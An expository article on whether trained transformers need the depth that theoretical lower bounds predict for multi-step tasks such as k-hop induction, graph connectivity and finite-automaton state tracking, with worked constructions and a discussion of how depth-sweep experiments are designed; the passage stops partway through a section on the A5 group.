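# Do trained transformers need the depth that theory predicts? Lower bounds for multi-step tasks and the experiments that test them

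## Layers, hops and what a depth lower bound claims

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Designers choose the number of layers before training, and every input, easy or hard, goes through all of them.

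That looks like a problem for tasks that need many steps in a fixed order. Following a chain of references, for example, requires finding where the first one leads before looking up the second. Theorists have proved for several such tasks that the number of layers must grow with the length of the chain, often in proportion to the logarithm of that length. The proofs apply to networks of limited size, and some rest on unproved conjectures. Other researchers have trained small transformers of different depths on the same tasks and looked for the depth at which the models began to succeed. The two kinds of result are hard to compare, because the proofs cover every possible network within the size limit and the experiments test only a few trained ones.

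### Inside a layer

The network keeps a vector of $m$ numbers at every position in the sequence, where $m$ is the network's width. This vector initially encodes the token and its position. Each layer then adds to it, first through attention and then through a feed-forward part. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. Multiplying the current vector at position $i$ by three learned matrices gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one,

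$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(s_{ij'})},$$

and position $i$ receives the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. If one score is far above the rest, almost all the weight falls on a single position, and attention works as a lookup: it fetches the value stored wherever the key matches the query. A layer usually runs several such computations side by side with separate matrices. These are its heads, $H$ of them. In models that generate text, a causal mask sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever $j$ comes after $i$, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

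The feed-forward part applies the same small network to each position's vector separately and moves nothing between positions. Theoretical work often makes very generous assumptions about what it can compute. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) let it compute any function in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, so their limits come only from how much information can travel between positions.

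Depth, written $L$, is the number of layers. It matters because information crosses between positions once per layer. If the query for one lookup depends on the result of another, the two lookups cannot happen in the same layer. For many tasks, though, $k$ dependent lookups can take fewer than $k$ layers, because every position works at the same time and a layer can join two jumps of equal length into one. This technique, called pointer doubling, doubles the reach with each layer, so the depth needed can grow with the logarithm of $k$.

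The last quantity is numerical precision, the number of bits $p$ in each number. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), most theorists let $p$ grow with the logarithm of the sequence length $N$. This is a compromise between unlimited precision, which makes the model unrealistically powerful, and a constant number of bits, which stops it from averaging evenly over long inputs. Logarithmic precision is about enough to write down a position in the sequence. For example, ten bits can distinguish 1,024 positions.

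A depth lower bound in this setting must also limit width. As Sanford and colleagues point out, once the width $m$ reaches $N$, a transformer can gather the whole input into one vector. A feed-forward part with unlimited computational power can then compute any answer from that vector, so extra depth would not help.

### Four tasks

In the $k$-hop task, each of the $k$ hops goes from a token to its last earlier occurrence, then to the token just after that. Sanford and colleagues give the example string *baebcabebdea*, starting from the final *a*. The last earlier *a* is in position 6 and is followed by *b*, so one hop gives *b*. The last *b* before that one is in position 4 and is followed by *c*, so two hops give *c*. There is no earlier *c*, so the correct output for three hops is a null symbol. The one-hop version is called the "induction heads" task, after attention heads that researchers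 found doing this in real language models.

Pointer chasing applies given functions one after another. Suppose $f$ sends 1 to 3, $g$ sends 3 to 2 and $h$ sends 2 to 1. Starting from 1, the answer is $h(g(f(1))) = 1$. The input contains the complete table of each function, but the output of $f$ determines which row of $g$ matters. Complexity theorists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, typically with several players who each hold one table and may exchange only short messages. Many lower bounds for transformers work by showing that a shallow network that solved the task would let the players solve the problem with less communication than it requires.

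State tracking means reporting the state of a finite automaton after each input symbol. The smallest interesting case is parity, where the automaton reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the answers are odd, odd, even, odd. The order of the symbols doesn't affect the final answer in parity, but it does in the A5 task, where the symbols are the 60 even permutations of five objects and the state is their running product. For example, rotating the first three places of ABCDE gives CABDE, and then rotating the last three gives CAEBD. The same two moves in the opposite order give EABCD. Counting how often each move occurred is therefore not enough to determine the answer, which makes A5 a standard hard case. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses it for its training experiments.

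Graph connectivity asks whether a path joins two nodes. With edges 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5, nodes 1 and 3 are connected and nodes 1 and 5 are not. The measure of difficulty is the diameter, the largest number of edges on a shortest path between two connected nodes, which is 2 here. Papers differ in how they present the graph to the network. Sanford and colleagues list the edges as pairs of node tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal write out a full table of which nodes share an edge, with $n^2$ entries for $n$ nodes, and add $n^3$ blank tokens as working space.

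### Enough layers, too few layers, and what training found

Sanford and colleagues give explicit weights for a masked transformer with one head, constant width and $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers that computes k-hop correctly on every string. This construction shows that six layers are enough for $k = 16$, but it doesn't show whether five would be.

A lower bound is a proof that every network below some depth and some size gets at least one input wrong. Sanford and colleagues prove a lower bound for k-hop that holds only if an unproved conjecture is true. The conjecture is about many machines that work in parallel and exchange messages in rounds, each with a memory much smaller than the input. It states that these machines need a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell one cycle of $N$ nodes from two cycles of $N/2$ nodes. If this is true, any masked transformer that computes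 k-hop exactly, with the product $mH$ below about $k^{1-\epsilon}$ for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$, has depth at least a constant times $\log k$.

The theorem does not fix that constant, and it applies in the limit, as $k$ and the length of the string grow together. So it does not rule out a five-layer or even a three-layer network for 16 hops. The often-stated prediction of six layers at $k = 16$ comes from the construction, since the lower bound gives only the rate at which the required depth grows.

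The claims that no fixed depth suffices for A5 or for connectivity at every length depend on standard conjectures of complexity theory, while some other results need no conjecture. Other bounds restrict size at a given depth. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task (2024)* proves that solving the one-hop task takes an exponentially larger transformer with one layer than with two. This rules out small one-layer networks but not very large ones.

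These results concern expressivity, meaning what some setting of the weights can compute. This can differ greatly from learnability, which is about what training finds. Parity is the clearest example. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finite automata covers it, so for any chosen length there are weights that compute it. Yet *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that small transformers fail on parity even on the data they trained on. Several theories predict that parity is hard because transformers cannot express it. Parity was hard in these experiments, but the failure on training data suggests that the cause is optimization.

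*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions (2026)* shows that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely has a significant number of strings on which changing any single symbol does not change the output. Parity has no such strings, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The paper concludes that transformers provably cannot learn parity on long enough inputs, regardless of whether the architecture can express it.

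### What counts as a test

A network with too few layers could get 97% of its test strings right without contradicting a worst-case lower bound, which requires only that the network fail on at least one input. In the k-hop experiments of Sanford and colleagues, each input had 99 letters from a four-letter alphabet, with no letter twice in a row. There are about $2 \times 10^{47}$ such strings, and the test used 100 of them for each $k$.

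Random strings are also fairly easy. Under that sampling rule, a letter's last earlier occurrence is four places back on average, so each hop moves about three places to the left and 16 hops cover roughly 48 places. A string built to scatter the hops could be much harder. Sanford and colleagues name the small alphabet and the random strings as one likely reason why their shallowest networks had some success on tasks that should have been beyond them. They name width as another. Their smaller networks had $m = 128$ for a context of 100 tokens, which is outside the range the theorem covers.

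Failed training runs can't establish a lower bound either, however many there are, because training can miss a solution that exists, as it does with parity. A shallow network that fails may simply have trained badly. When a deep network fails at a task that a construction guarantees it can solve, the failure shows only that training missed the solution.

A conditional lower bound has the form "if the conjecture holds, then depth must grow". A family of small networks that were shallower than the bound permits, yet correct on every input at every length, would refute the conjecture and so undermine the bound. A training run is unlikely to produce such a family by itself, though a trained network might give a theorist the idea for one.

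Average-case bounds are an exception, because they limit how often a network can be right on inputs from a stated distribution. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* mentions one for one-layer networks on a function-composition task close to two-hop. Accuracy on samples from the bound's distribution would be a fair test of it.

For the rest, an experiment across depths measures learnability. If success begins at the depth of the known construction, this suggests that training finds a solution about as soon as the network is deep enough for that construction, and finds no shallower solution that works as well. This result is informative because the theorems don't guarantee it. If the network succeeds at a smaller depth, it has a shortcut, which may be exact or may work only on typical inputs. Testing it on longer or deliberately difficult inputs and examining its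 internals can help tell which. If success begins only at a greater depth, training has failed to find a solution that a shallower network could implement.

### Running a depth sweep

A depth sweep trains otherwise similar networks at several depths on one task. Adding layers also adds parameters, so a deeper network may perform better because it is bigger. In the k-hop sweep of Sanford and colleagues, at width 128, the two-layer network has 413,440 parameters and the six-layer network has 1,206,528. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models (2023)* makes deeper models narrower to keep the total at 41, 134 or 374 million parameters. That is sensible for language models but awkward for testing a depth bound, because it changes the width, which the theorem caps.

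A cleaner design varies depth at a fixed width and varies width in a separate series. Merrill and Sabharwal do this on A5, with one series at width 512 and depths from 6 to 24, and another at depth 6 and widths from 128 to 1,024. Sanford and colleagues also repeated their sweep at width 256 with twice as many heads, and found that doubling the width helped about as much as adding one layer. Their wide two-layer network has 1,613,312 parameters, more than the narrow six-layer one, yet it performs about like a narrow three-layer network, so parameter count cannot explain the differences between depths in that experiment.

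The networks must also train on the same distribution of inputs, with either the same number of examples or the same supply of fresh ones. They must train for the same number of steps, and for long enough that the slower networks have finished improving. Otherwise the sweep measures how fast the networks learn. The k-hop runs each had 100,000 steps, with 32 new strings per step.

Learning rate is a subtler problem, because a single value can suit some depths better than others. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained language models with 2 to 128 layers and found that under standard settings the best learning rate and the best scale for the initial weights both shift with depth, so settings tuned on a shallow model handicap deep ones. Rescaling what each layer adds, in inverse proportion to depth, removed most of this shift in their tests. Wong, Xu and colleagues (2026),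 in *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness*, applied a similar rescaling to GPT-2 models over the same range of depths and still saw the best tested rate fall at the largest depths with AdamW, a very common optimizer. The problem is probably small for a sweep from two to six layers at a single rate, like the k-hop one. It is a greater concern for a sweep that reaches 24 layers, where the likely error is to place the threshold too high or to miss a benefit of depth.

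The random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Merrill and Sabharwal trained several seeds per configuration and kept the best. This tests whether training can find a solution, since one success is enough to show that it can, whereas averaging over seeds tests whether training usually finds one. Either way, each depth needs the same number of seeds, because the best of ten runs tends to beat the best of three.

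The choice of accuracy cutoff can change the threshold substantially. A worst-case theorem has a cutoff of 100% on all inputs, which no experiment can check at these lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal count a network as successful up to the furthest position where it is still at least 95% accurate. If a network got each hop wrong 1% of the time and never recovered, its accuracy after $k$ hops would be $0.99^k$, so it would pass a 95% cutoff up to 5 hops, a 90% cutoff up to 10, and a 50% cutoff up to 68. The cutoff hardly matters when accuracy drops sharply, but when accuracy declines gradually, the "required depth" is partly the experimenter's decision, and the full curve is more informative than the threshold.

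Accuracy also depends on which answers are scored. In *baebcabebdea*, only two of the twelve positions have a real answer at three hops, so a network that outputs the null symbol everywhere would be 83% accurate without following any pointers. Sanford and colleagues leave null answers out of their error rate for this reason. Including them could have made networks of every depth look better at large $k$, where null answers are more common.

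## Pointer and graph tasks: proofs that depth grows with the logarithm of the hop count

The logarithm in the k-hop theorems comes from comparing transformers to clusters of computers. Massively Parallel Computation (MPC) is an idealized model of a cluster, in which a dataset too large for one machine is split across many. In each round, every machine works on its own share of the data, and then the machines exchange results. Sanford and colleagues proved that one transformer layer can simulate one round of MPC, and that a constant number of rounds can simulate one layer. A shallow transformer can therefore solve any task that MPC solves in few rounds, and a task that needs many rounds also needs many layers.

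### Layers as rounds of communication

An MPC protocol for an input of $n$ words (numbers of about $\log n$ bits) runs on many machines, each with memory for $s$ words. The memory is much smaller than the input, with $s$ about $n^\delta$ for some $\delta < 1$. In each round, every machine can compute any function of what it has in memory and then send messages. No machine may send or receive more than $s$ words per round. Protocols are measured by their number of rounds, and local computation is not counted.

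Some tasks take only a few rounds of communication. Suppose there are a million machines with room for 1,000 words each. One machine can send a word to 1,000 others, and each of those can send it to 1,000 more, so all the machines have it after two rounds. Sorting also takes a constant number of rounds, as Sanford and colleagues explain in a talk on this work. Finding the connected components of a sparse graph is harder, and the known algorithms take a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the graph's diameter.

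The first simulation turns an $R$-round protocol into a transformer with $R+1$ layers. Each position in the sequence simulates one machine. The functions that produce queries, keys and values do the local computation, and attention delivers the messages. Attention returns an average, so if three machines write to machine 7, position 7 receives the mean of three vectors, and their messages may be impossible to separate. Each sender therefore writes several copies of every message into different slots of its vector, following a fixed pattern that guarantees at least one copy of each message lands in a slot no other message occupies. A flag in every slot lets the receiver distinguish slots with a single message from those where messages collided.

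This redundancy requires a large width. A machine can receive up to $s$ messages from each of up to $s$ senders, or $s^2$ messages in total, and the pattern needs roughly $s^4$ slots. The resulting width is of order $n^{4\delta}\log n$, with order $\log\log n$ heads. Depth no longer matters in this model once the width reaches $n$, so the simulation is informative only when $\delta$ is below 1/4. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) later reduced the width to order $n^{\delta+\epsilon}$ for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$, with depth still proportional to $R$.

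The second simulation goes the other way, using a protocol to simulate a transformer with $L$ layers in which width times heads, $mH$, is at most about $N^\delta$, where $N$ is the sequence length. For any $\delta'$ between $\delta$ and 1, the protocol computes the same output in order $L/(\delta'-\delta)$ rounds, using about $N^2$ machines with memory $N^{\delta'}$. There is one machine for each token and one for each pair of tokens, which computes the score between them. A token's machine can't send its query to all $N$ of the pair machines that need it at once, so a tree of relay machines passes the copies on. The weighted values return through the same tree, and the relays add up partial sums.

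The height of the tree depends on $\delta$ and $\delta'$ but not on $N$, so each layer takes only a constant number of rounds. With $\delta = 1/2$ and $\delta' = 3/4$, the tree has about four levels and the proof uses about 11 rounds per layer. A proof that some task needs 110 rounds would then show only that a transformer needs 10 layers. This is one reason the lower bounds give a growth rate but no usable layer count.

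### Eight hops in five layers

For k-hop, Sanford and colleagues built their one-head, constant-width network directly, without the general simulation. The case $k = 8$ shows how the network uses pointer doubling.

One example is the 18-letter string *abcabcabcabcabcabc*, starting from the final *c*. The answer is easy to check by hand because the last earlier occurrence of a letter is always three places back, so each hop moves two places to the left. The network does not use this pattern, and the same five layers work on any string.

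| Layer | What every position looks up | What position 18 then holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the letter just before it | *b*, from position 17 |
| 2 | the latest position whose preceding letter matches its own letter | a pointer to position 16 (one hop) |
| 3 | the one-hop pointer stored where its own pointer leads | a pointer to position 14 (two hops) |
| 4 | the two-hop pointer stored there | a pointer to position 10 (four hops) |
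| 5 | the four-hop pointer stored there | a pointer to position 2 (eight hops), and its letter, *b* |

The network first saves depth at layer 3. Position 18 has a pointer to position 16, and position 16 has one to position 14, because both positions did the same lookup at the same time. A single layer can join the two pointers. Most of the pointers that the network computes are useless for the question at position 18, but because it computes them all, it doesn't have to select the useful ones in advance.

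The construction lets a vector of constant size point at one position among thousands by placing the positions around a circle. Position $j$ has the key $(\cos(2\pi j/N), \sin(2\pi j/N))$, and a query for position $j$ is the same vector. Their dot product is exactly 1 at the right position and falls short of 1 by at least order $1/N^2$ everywhere else. Multiplying the scores by a large enough factor then puts practically all of the attention on the right position, and logarithmic precision is enough to represent the numbers. Layer 2 uses a similar circle on which each letter has its own arc. Within an arc, the keys are in order of position, so the best match is the latest one.

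The general formula, $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, gives five for $k = 8$, but it is doubtful when $k$ is not a power of two. For those hop counts, the proof keeps a second pointer that adds up the powers of two that make up $k$, and the recursion as printed is one layer short. For $k = 3$ the formula gives three layers, but after three layers the pointers in the table have reached only two hops. A fourth layer fixes this, and in general $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil + 2$ layers are enough. The two formulas give the same depth at 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops and differ by one layer in between. The corrected formula also fits Sanford and colleagues' summary of their trained networks, in which five layers handled up to 8 hops and six layers up to 16.

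### The conjecture under the lower bound

The argument that depth must grow depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. Under this conjecture, machines that receive a graph's edges in no particular order need order $\log N$ rounds to tell one cycle of $N$ nodes from two cycles of $N/2$ nodes. The conjecture applies whenever each machine's memory is at most $N^{\delta}$ for some $\delta < 1$ and the number of machines is polynomial in $N$.

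The conjecture is plausible because every node has exactly two neighbours in both graphs, so a machine that holds a few edges cannot use them to tell the graphs apart. Following the cycle one edge at a time would take about $N/2$ steps. Doubling reduces this to about $\log_2 N$, and the conjecture is that no method improves on doubling by more than a constant factor. Many researchers have worked on connectivity in this model without finding such a method.

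Proving the conjecture would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Consider a Boolean circuit made of two-input gates, with depth proportional to $\log n$. Across $\log_2 s$ consecutive levels, each output depends on at most $s$ inputs, so one machine can receive those inputs and evaluate that part of the circuit alone. The whole circuit then takes a constant number of rounds. Proving that the cycle puzzle needs more than a constant number of rounds would therefore prove that no such circuit solves it, and nobody has proved a result of that kind for any problem solvable in polynomial time. *Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) credits Roughgarden and co-authors with turning this connection into a formal barrier in 2018, and describes the conjecture as widely believed.

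The link to k-hop is a way of writing a graph as a string. For each edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, the proof writes nine symbols:

$$\star \; u \; \dagger \; v \; u \; \dagger \; v \; \star \; \_$$

Suppose a hop starts from a $u$ to the right of this block. The last earlier $u$ is the fifth symbol, which is followed by $\dagger$. The last $\dagger$ before that one is the third symbol, which is followed by $v$. So two hops cross the edge from $u$ to $v$. Two hops from $v$ go through the stars and arrive at $u$.

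Hops only move left, but the next edge of the cycle may be further right in the list. The proof therefore repeats the full list of edges $k/2$ times, so that there is always another copy to the left. The string ends with the symbol for node 1, so the walk starts there. In a graph with $k$ edges, $k$ hops cross $k/2$ edges. This brings the walk back to node 1 if the graph is two cycles of length $k/2$, or to the node on the opposite side if it is one cycle. The answer to the k-hop question therefore shows whether the graph has one cycle or two.

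A shallow transformer for k-hop would then give a fast protocol in which the machines build the string in a constant number of rounds, simulate the transformer, and read the last output. If the conjecture is true, the protocol needs at least order $\log k$ rounds, so the transformer needs at least order $\log k$ layers. The condition that $mH$ stay below about $k^{1-\epsilon}$ keeps each machine's memory smaller than the graph, since a machine that could hold all $k$ edges could solve the problem on its own.

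The string in the proof is $4.5k^2 + 1$ symbols long, so the theorem covers only hop counts that grow as a power of the context length $N$, up to about $\sqrt{N}$. For 16 hops, the hard strings have 1,153 symbols from an alphabet of 19. The k-hop experiments used strings of 99 letters from an alphabet of four, so they could not have included any of these hard strings.

### Connectivity

The same two simulations determine the depth of graph connectivity up to a constant factor, again if the conjecture holds. For the upper bound, Sanford and colleagues converted an MPC algorithm by Coy and Czumaj into a transformer with order $\log D$ layers. It finds the connected components of any graph that has about $N$ nodes and edges and whose components have diameter at most $D$. Its width is of order $N^\epsilon$ for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$, and it has order $\log\log N$ heads.

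The lower bound is more direct than for k-hop because the cycle puzzle is itself a connectivity question. Any transformer that decides connectivity up to diameter $D$, with $mH$ at most about $D^{1-\epsilon}$, needs order $\log D$ layers. The bound requires $D$ to grow at least as a power of $N$, so it doesn't cover graphs with very small diameters, such as $D = \log N$. When $D$ is smaller than $N$, the proof pads the input with many copies of the cycle graph, each joined to the first by one edge, without raising the diameter above $D$.

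In the follow-up, Sanford and colleagues extend the result for connectivity to cycle detection, bipartiteness, planarity testing and minimum spanning forest, since a constant number of rounds can convert connectivity into any of these problems and back. Under the conjecture, all of these problems need order $\log N$ layers if the width is a small power of $N$. Adding blank tokens as working space doesn't remove this requirement, even if their number is a large polynomial in $N$. Counting the triangles in a graph takes less depth, since order $\log\log N$ layers suffice with enough blank tokens.

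For reachability in a directed graph, where edges can be followed only one way, the follow-up gives a transformer of logarithmic depth only at a width above $\sqrt{N}$. It leaves open whether a narrow network with blank tokens could also solve the task at that depth. The construction by Merrill and Sabharwal appears to show that it could. Their construction handles directed graphs at logarithmic depth and fixed width, although it takes the graph as a complete table instead of a list of edges.

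### Squaring a reachability table

Merrill and Sabharwal's method is the textbook one. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if there is a path from node $i$ to node $j$ with at most $2^\ell$ edges. $B_0$ is just the table of edges, with every node also counted as reaching itself. To get from one table to the next, note that a path of up to $2^{\ell+1}$ edges has a midpoint, some node $k$ that splits it into two paths of up to $2^\ell$ edges:

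$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

This amounts to squaring a matrix of zeros and ones. On the path 1→2→3→4→5, the first squaring adds pairs two steps apart, and the second adds pairs three or four steps apart, including 1 and 5.

Each squaring takes two layers. The $n^3$ blank tokens each handle one triple $(i,k,j)$. In the first layer, the blank token for $(i,k,j)$ looks up the table entries for $(i,k)$ and $(k,j)$ and records whether both are true. In the second, the table entry for $(i,j)$ averages over the $n$ blank tokens that share its $i$ and $j$, and becomes true if the average is above zero. Because the blank tokens come after the table, the second layer has to read from later positions. This requires some heads without a causal mask, and ordinary text-generating models have no such heads.

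Another 17 layers come before the first squaring. They are mostly bookkeeping, as each token has to work out from its position in the sequence which pair or triple it stands for, and that requires integer division. One last layer reads off the answer for the two nodes in the question. The total is

$$18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

layers for a graph with $n$ nodes. The two squaring layers have the same weights every time, so a single set of weights works for graphs of any size if the network repeats those layers often enough.

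With 32 layers, the depth of some small language models, the formula leaves 14 layers for squaring. That allows seven squarings, so the largest graph has $2^7 = 128$ nodes. (A simplified formula in the same paper gives 64 because it rounds the logarithm up further.) With 80 layers, the limit is 31 squarings and about 2.1 billion nodes, which Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded. These limits consider only depth. The number of blank tokens also grows, from 2,097,152 at 128 nodes to about $10^{28}$ at 2.1 billion nodes.

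The 18 fixed layers also make the formula less informative about small experiments. Even a graph with two nodes would need 20 layers, so a trained network should not be expected to begin succeeding at the depth of this construction. Experiments can more usefully test the slope, which is two layers for every doubling of the number of nodes. If the diameter is known to be at most $D$, then $\lceil \log_2 D \rceil$ squarings suffice, and the two layers are added for every doubling of the diameter instead.

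To show that depth has to grow at all, Merrill and Sabharwal rely not on the cycle conjecture but on the conjecture that connectivity is outside TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when their gates can count. Most complexity theorists believe this. Fixed-depth transformers can only solve problems in TC⁰, so if the conjecture is true, no fixed depth is enough for graphs of every size, even when the width grows as any polynomial in the input length. The cycle conjecture is a stronger assumption because it implies that even logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates, which can solve everything in TC⁰, can't solve connectivity. It also gives the rate of growth, $\log D$, but only for narrow networks.

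### Recurrent networks and cheaper attention

Pointer doubling works because all positions can simultaneously look up any earlier position. Recurrent networks instead read a sequence from left to right and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Sanford and colleagues proved, without relying on a conjecture, that a recurrent network with $L$ layers and $m$ bits of memory per layer can compute k-hop only if $L \ge k$ or $m$ is at least of order $N/k^6$. This bound covers Mamba because it runs as a recurrent network after training.

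The proof uses $k$ players who share a blackboard, each holding one of $k$ consecutive pieces of the string. In every round, the players write in order from the leftmost piece to the rightmost. In the hard strings, each hop leads to the next piece to the left, so at first only the rightmost player can make progress, and that player writes last. The player to their left can use the result only in the second round, the next player only in the third, and so on, for $k$ rounds in all. Assadi and N proved in 2021 that the players can't do substantially better unless they write very long messages. A recurrent network with $L$ layers would give them an $L$-round method, because in each round every player could run one layer over their own piece and write down the memory for the next player to continue from.

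This bound is strong in $k$ but weak in the size of the memory. With a million tokens and four hops, $N/k^6$ is about 244 bits, and at ten hops it is a single bit, before allowing for an unspecified constant. Real recurrent models have far larger memories, so the theorem doesn't rule out their handling ten hops with a few layers. It constrains them only when the context is extremely long relative to the number of hops.

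In their talk, however, Sanford and colleagues describe these bounds as average-case, so an experiment that used the same distribution could test them through accuracy alone. That distribution consists of random matchings between large layers of nodes, which is quite different from random strings over four letters.

Several forms of attention that use less compute fail in the same way. Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, so its compute grows with $N^2$. Performer and similar designs avoid this by replacing the softmax with a product of two simpler functions, one applied to the query and one to the key. The model can then add up the keys and values once, in a table of fixed size, and use that table for every query. The blackboard players can compute such a layer in one round if each writes down the table for their own piece. Such a network therefore needs $k$ layers, or tables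 with at least order $N/k^6$ bits in total.

Longformer lets each token attend only to its neighbours within a window and to a sparse set of global tokens that every token can attend to. The players would then write down the tokens near the edges of their pieces along with the global ones. The conclusion is the same unless the window is very wide or there are very many global tokens. A similar bound shows that a one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate tokens before it answers needs at least $k$ of them unless it is very large.

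This argument doesn't apply to standard attention because the weights depend on each query-key pair, so a player can't write one short summary of their piece that works for $N$ different queries.

Liu and colleagues showed that logarithmic depth does not require quadratic-time attention. Their approximate-nearest-neighbour attention, ANNA, sorts keys into buckets with hash functions that tend to put nearby vectors in the same bucket. Each query then averages only the values in the buckets it falls into. The running time grows more slowly than $N^2$ and approaches linear as the definition of "nearby" loosens.

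This is enough for k-hop, because each step of pointer doubling looks up one exact key, and hashing is good at finding exact matches. Liu and colleagues proved that an ANNA transformer can compute k-hop with order $\log k$ layers, though its width must grow as a small power of $N$, while the original construction needs only constant width. They also proved that ANNA transformers match MPC more closely than standard transformers do. Simulating an ANNA transformer takes close to $N$ machines instead of $N^2$. The lower bounds that follow from the cycle conjecture also apply to ANNA transformers, so order $\log k$ depth is probably optimal for them.

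The experiments with ANNA do not test whether depth grows with the logarithm of the hop count, because Liu and colleagues trained only on one-hop and a one-layer task of matching pairs of numbers. The one-hop strings came from the same setup as the earlier k-hop experiments. Because the hashing step has no useful gradient, they trained a softmax version and then converted it. With enough hash tables, the error of the converted two-layer network fell to about 0.1.

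## Finite automata: which ones a network of constant depth can simulate

Pointer doubling also works for finite automata. An automaton reads one symbol at a time and computes each state from the previous one as $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$, where $\sigma_t$ is the symbol at position $t$ and $\delta$ is the transition table. Applying this rule directly takes $n$ steps for $n$ symbols. A transformer can simulate the automaton in about $\log_2 n$ layers, and for many automata the number of layers needed does not depend on $n$.

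### Composing functions in a tree

Each symbol defines a function that maps each state to the next one. Reading a string means composing these functions. Composition is associative, so $(f \circ g) \circ h = f \circ (g \circ h)$, and the functions can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. Composing adjacent pairs therefore reduces eight functions to four, then two, then one, in three rounds.

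*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) describes a suitable automaton with states 0 to 4 and two symbols, here called *a* and *b*. Symbol *a* moves states 0 to 3 up by one and sends 4 to 0. Symbol *b* moves states 0 to 2 up by one, sends 3 to 0 and leaves 4 unchanged. If we list the destinations of states 0 to 4 in order, *a* is 12340 and *b* is 12304. The string *abbaaabb* works out as follows.

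| Round | Part of the string | Destinations of states 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *ab* | 23041 |
| 1 | *ba* | 23410 |
| 1 | *aa* | 23401 |
| 1 | *bb* | 23014 |
| 2 | *abba* | 41203 |
| 2 | *aabb* | 01423 |
| 3 | *abbaaabb* | 31402 |

The first digit of *abba* is 4, because *ab* sends state 0 to 2 and *ba* sends 2 to 4. The last row shows that a machine starting in state 0 ends in state 3. Reading one symbol at a time gives the same result, with the machine passing through states 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1, 2 and 3.

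As in the k-hop network, most of this work goes unused, but the second half of the string can be processed before the first half is finished, because its function is computed for every state in which the first half might end. This requires storing five numbers where a serial reader would store one.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022; a different Liu from the one behind ANNA) built this into a transformer in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. Their first theorem shows that a transformer with exactly $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers can simulate any finite automaton on strings of length $T$. In layer $\ell$, each position composes its own function with the one stored $2^{\ell-1}$ places back. One attention head reads the position's own function, a second reads the earlier one, and the feed-forward part composes them. For the five-state machine, each vector has only 12 coordinates: five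 for each function and two for the position.

Every position does this at once, so the network computes the state after every symbol. Position 5 covers two symbols after the first layer, four after the second, and everything back to the start after the third. Dummy positions before the string hold the function "go to the starting state", so a lookup that reaches back past the start still gives the correct state.

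### Automata that need no tree

The tree ignores any special structure in the automaton. Parity needs only one layer, because the order of the symbols doesn't matter. Attention with suitable weights counts the ones, and the feed-forward part determines whether the count is odd or even. In the construction of Liu and colleagues, the feed-forward part has to store an answer for every possible count, so its width grows with the length of the string. For parity over 100 symbols, their formula gives a width of 800.

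A memory unit also needs only one layer. Its state is the most recent symbol that wasn't blank, and attention can look that up directly.

Some automata in which order matters can be broken into such pieces. One example tracks a walker on a ring of five places, with one symbol for "advance" and one for "reverse direction". Advancing and then reversing leaves the walker in a different place from reversing and then advancing. But the walker's direction depends only on the parity of the number of reversals so far. Once a network has computed that parity at every position in the string, each "advance" becomes a known $+1$ or $-1$, and the walker's place is the sum of these steps modulo 5. For the string advance, advance, reverse, advance, reverse, advance, the steps are $+1, +1, -1, +1$, so a walker that starts at place 0 ends at place 2. The computation takes two counting stages, however long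 the string.

Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton breaks down into a cascade of memory units and groups, where each component can use the states of the ones before it. A group here is a set of reversible moves in which any sequence of moves is equivalent to a single move in the set. If all the groups break down further into counters, the groups and the automaton are called solvable. Liu and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton at a depth that does not depend on the length of the string.

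A constant depth can still be large. The theorem's general bound is of order $|Q|^2 \log |Q|$ layers for an automaton with $|Q|$ states. For five states, that is about 58 layers before allowing for an unspecified constant, and the tree needs that many only for strings of more than $10^{17}$ symbols. The bound on width also has a term that is doubly exponential in the number of states. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing how depth grows with string length than for building a network.

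Some automata can be simulated with far fewer layers. Liu and colleagues constructed a two-layer network that simulates a walker on a line with a wall at each end. Two layers are enough for any line length and any string length, but the width grows with both.

### Why A5 does not break into counters

A standard definition of solvable uses a combination of moves: do $x$, do $y$, undo $x$, undo $y$. The combination cancels out if the order of $x$ and $y$ doesn't matter. Otherwise it leaves a net effect, which can serve as $x$ or $y$ in the next round of combinations. A group is solvable if everything cancels after some fixed number of rounds. Parity takes one round. The walker on the ring takes two, because the first round leaves only advances, which can be done in any order.

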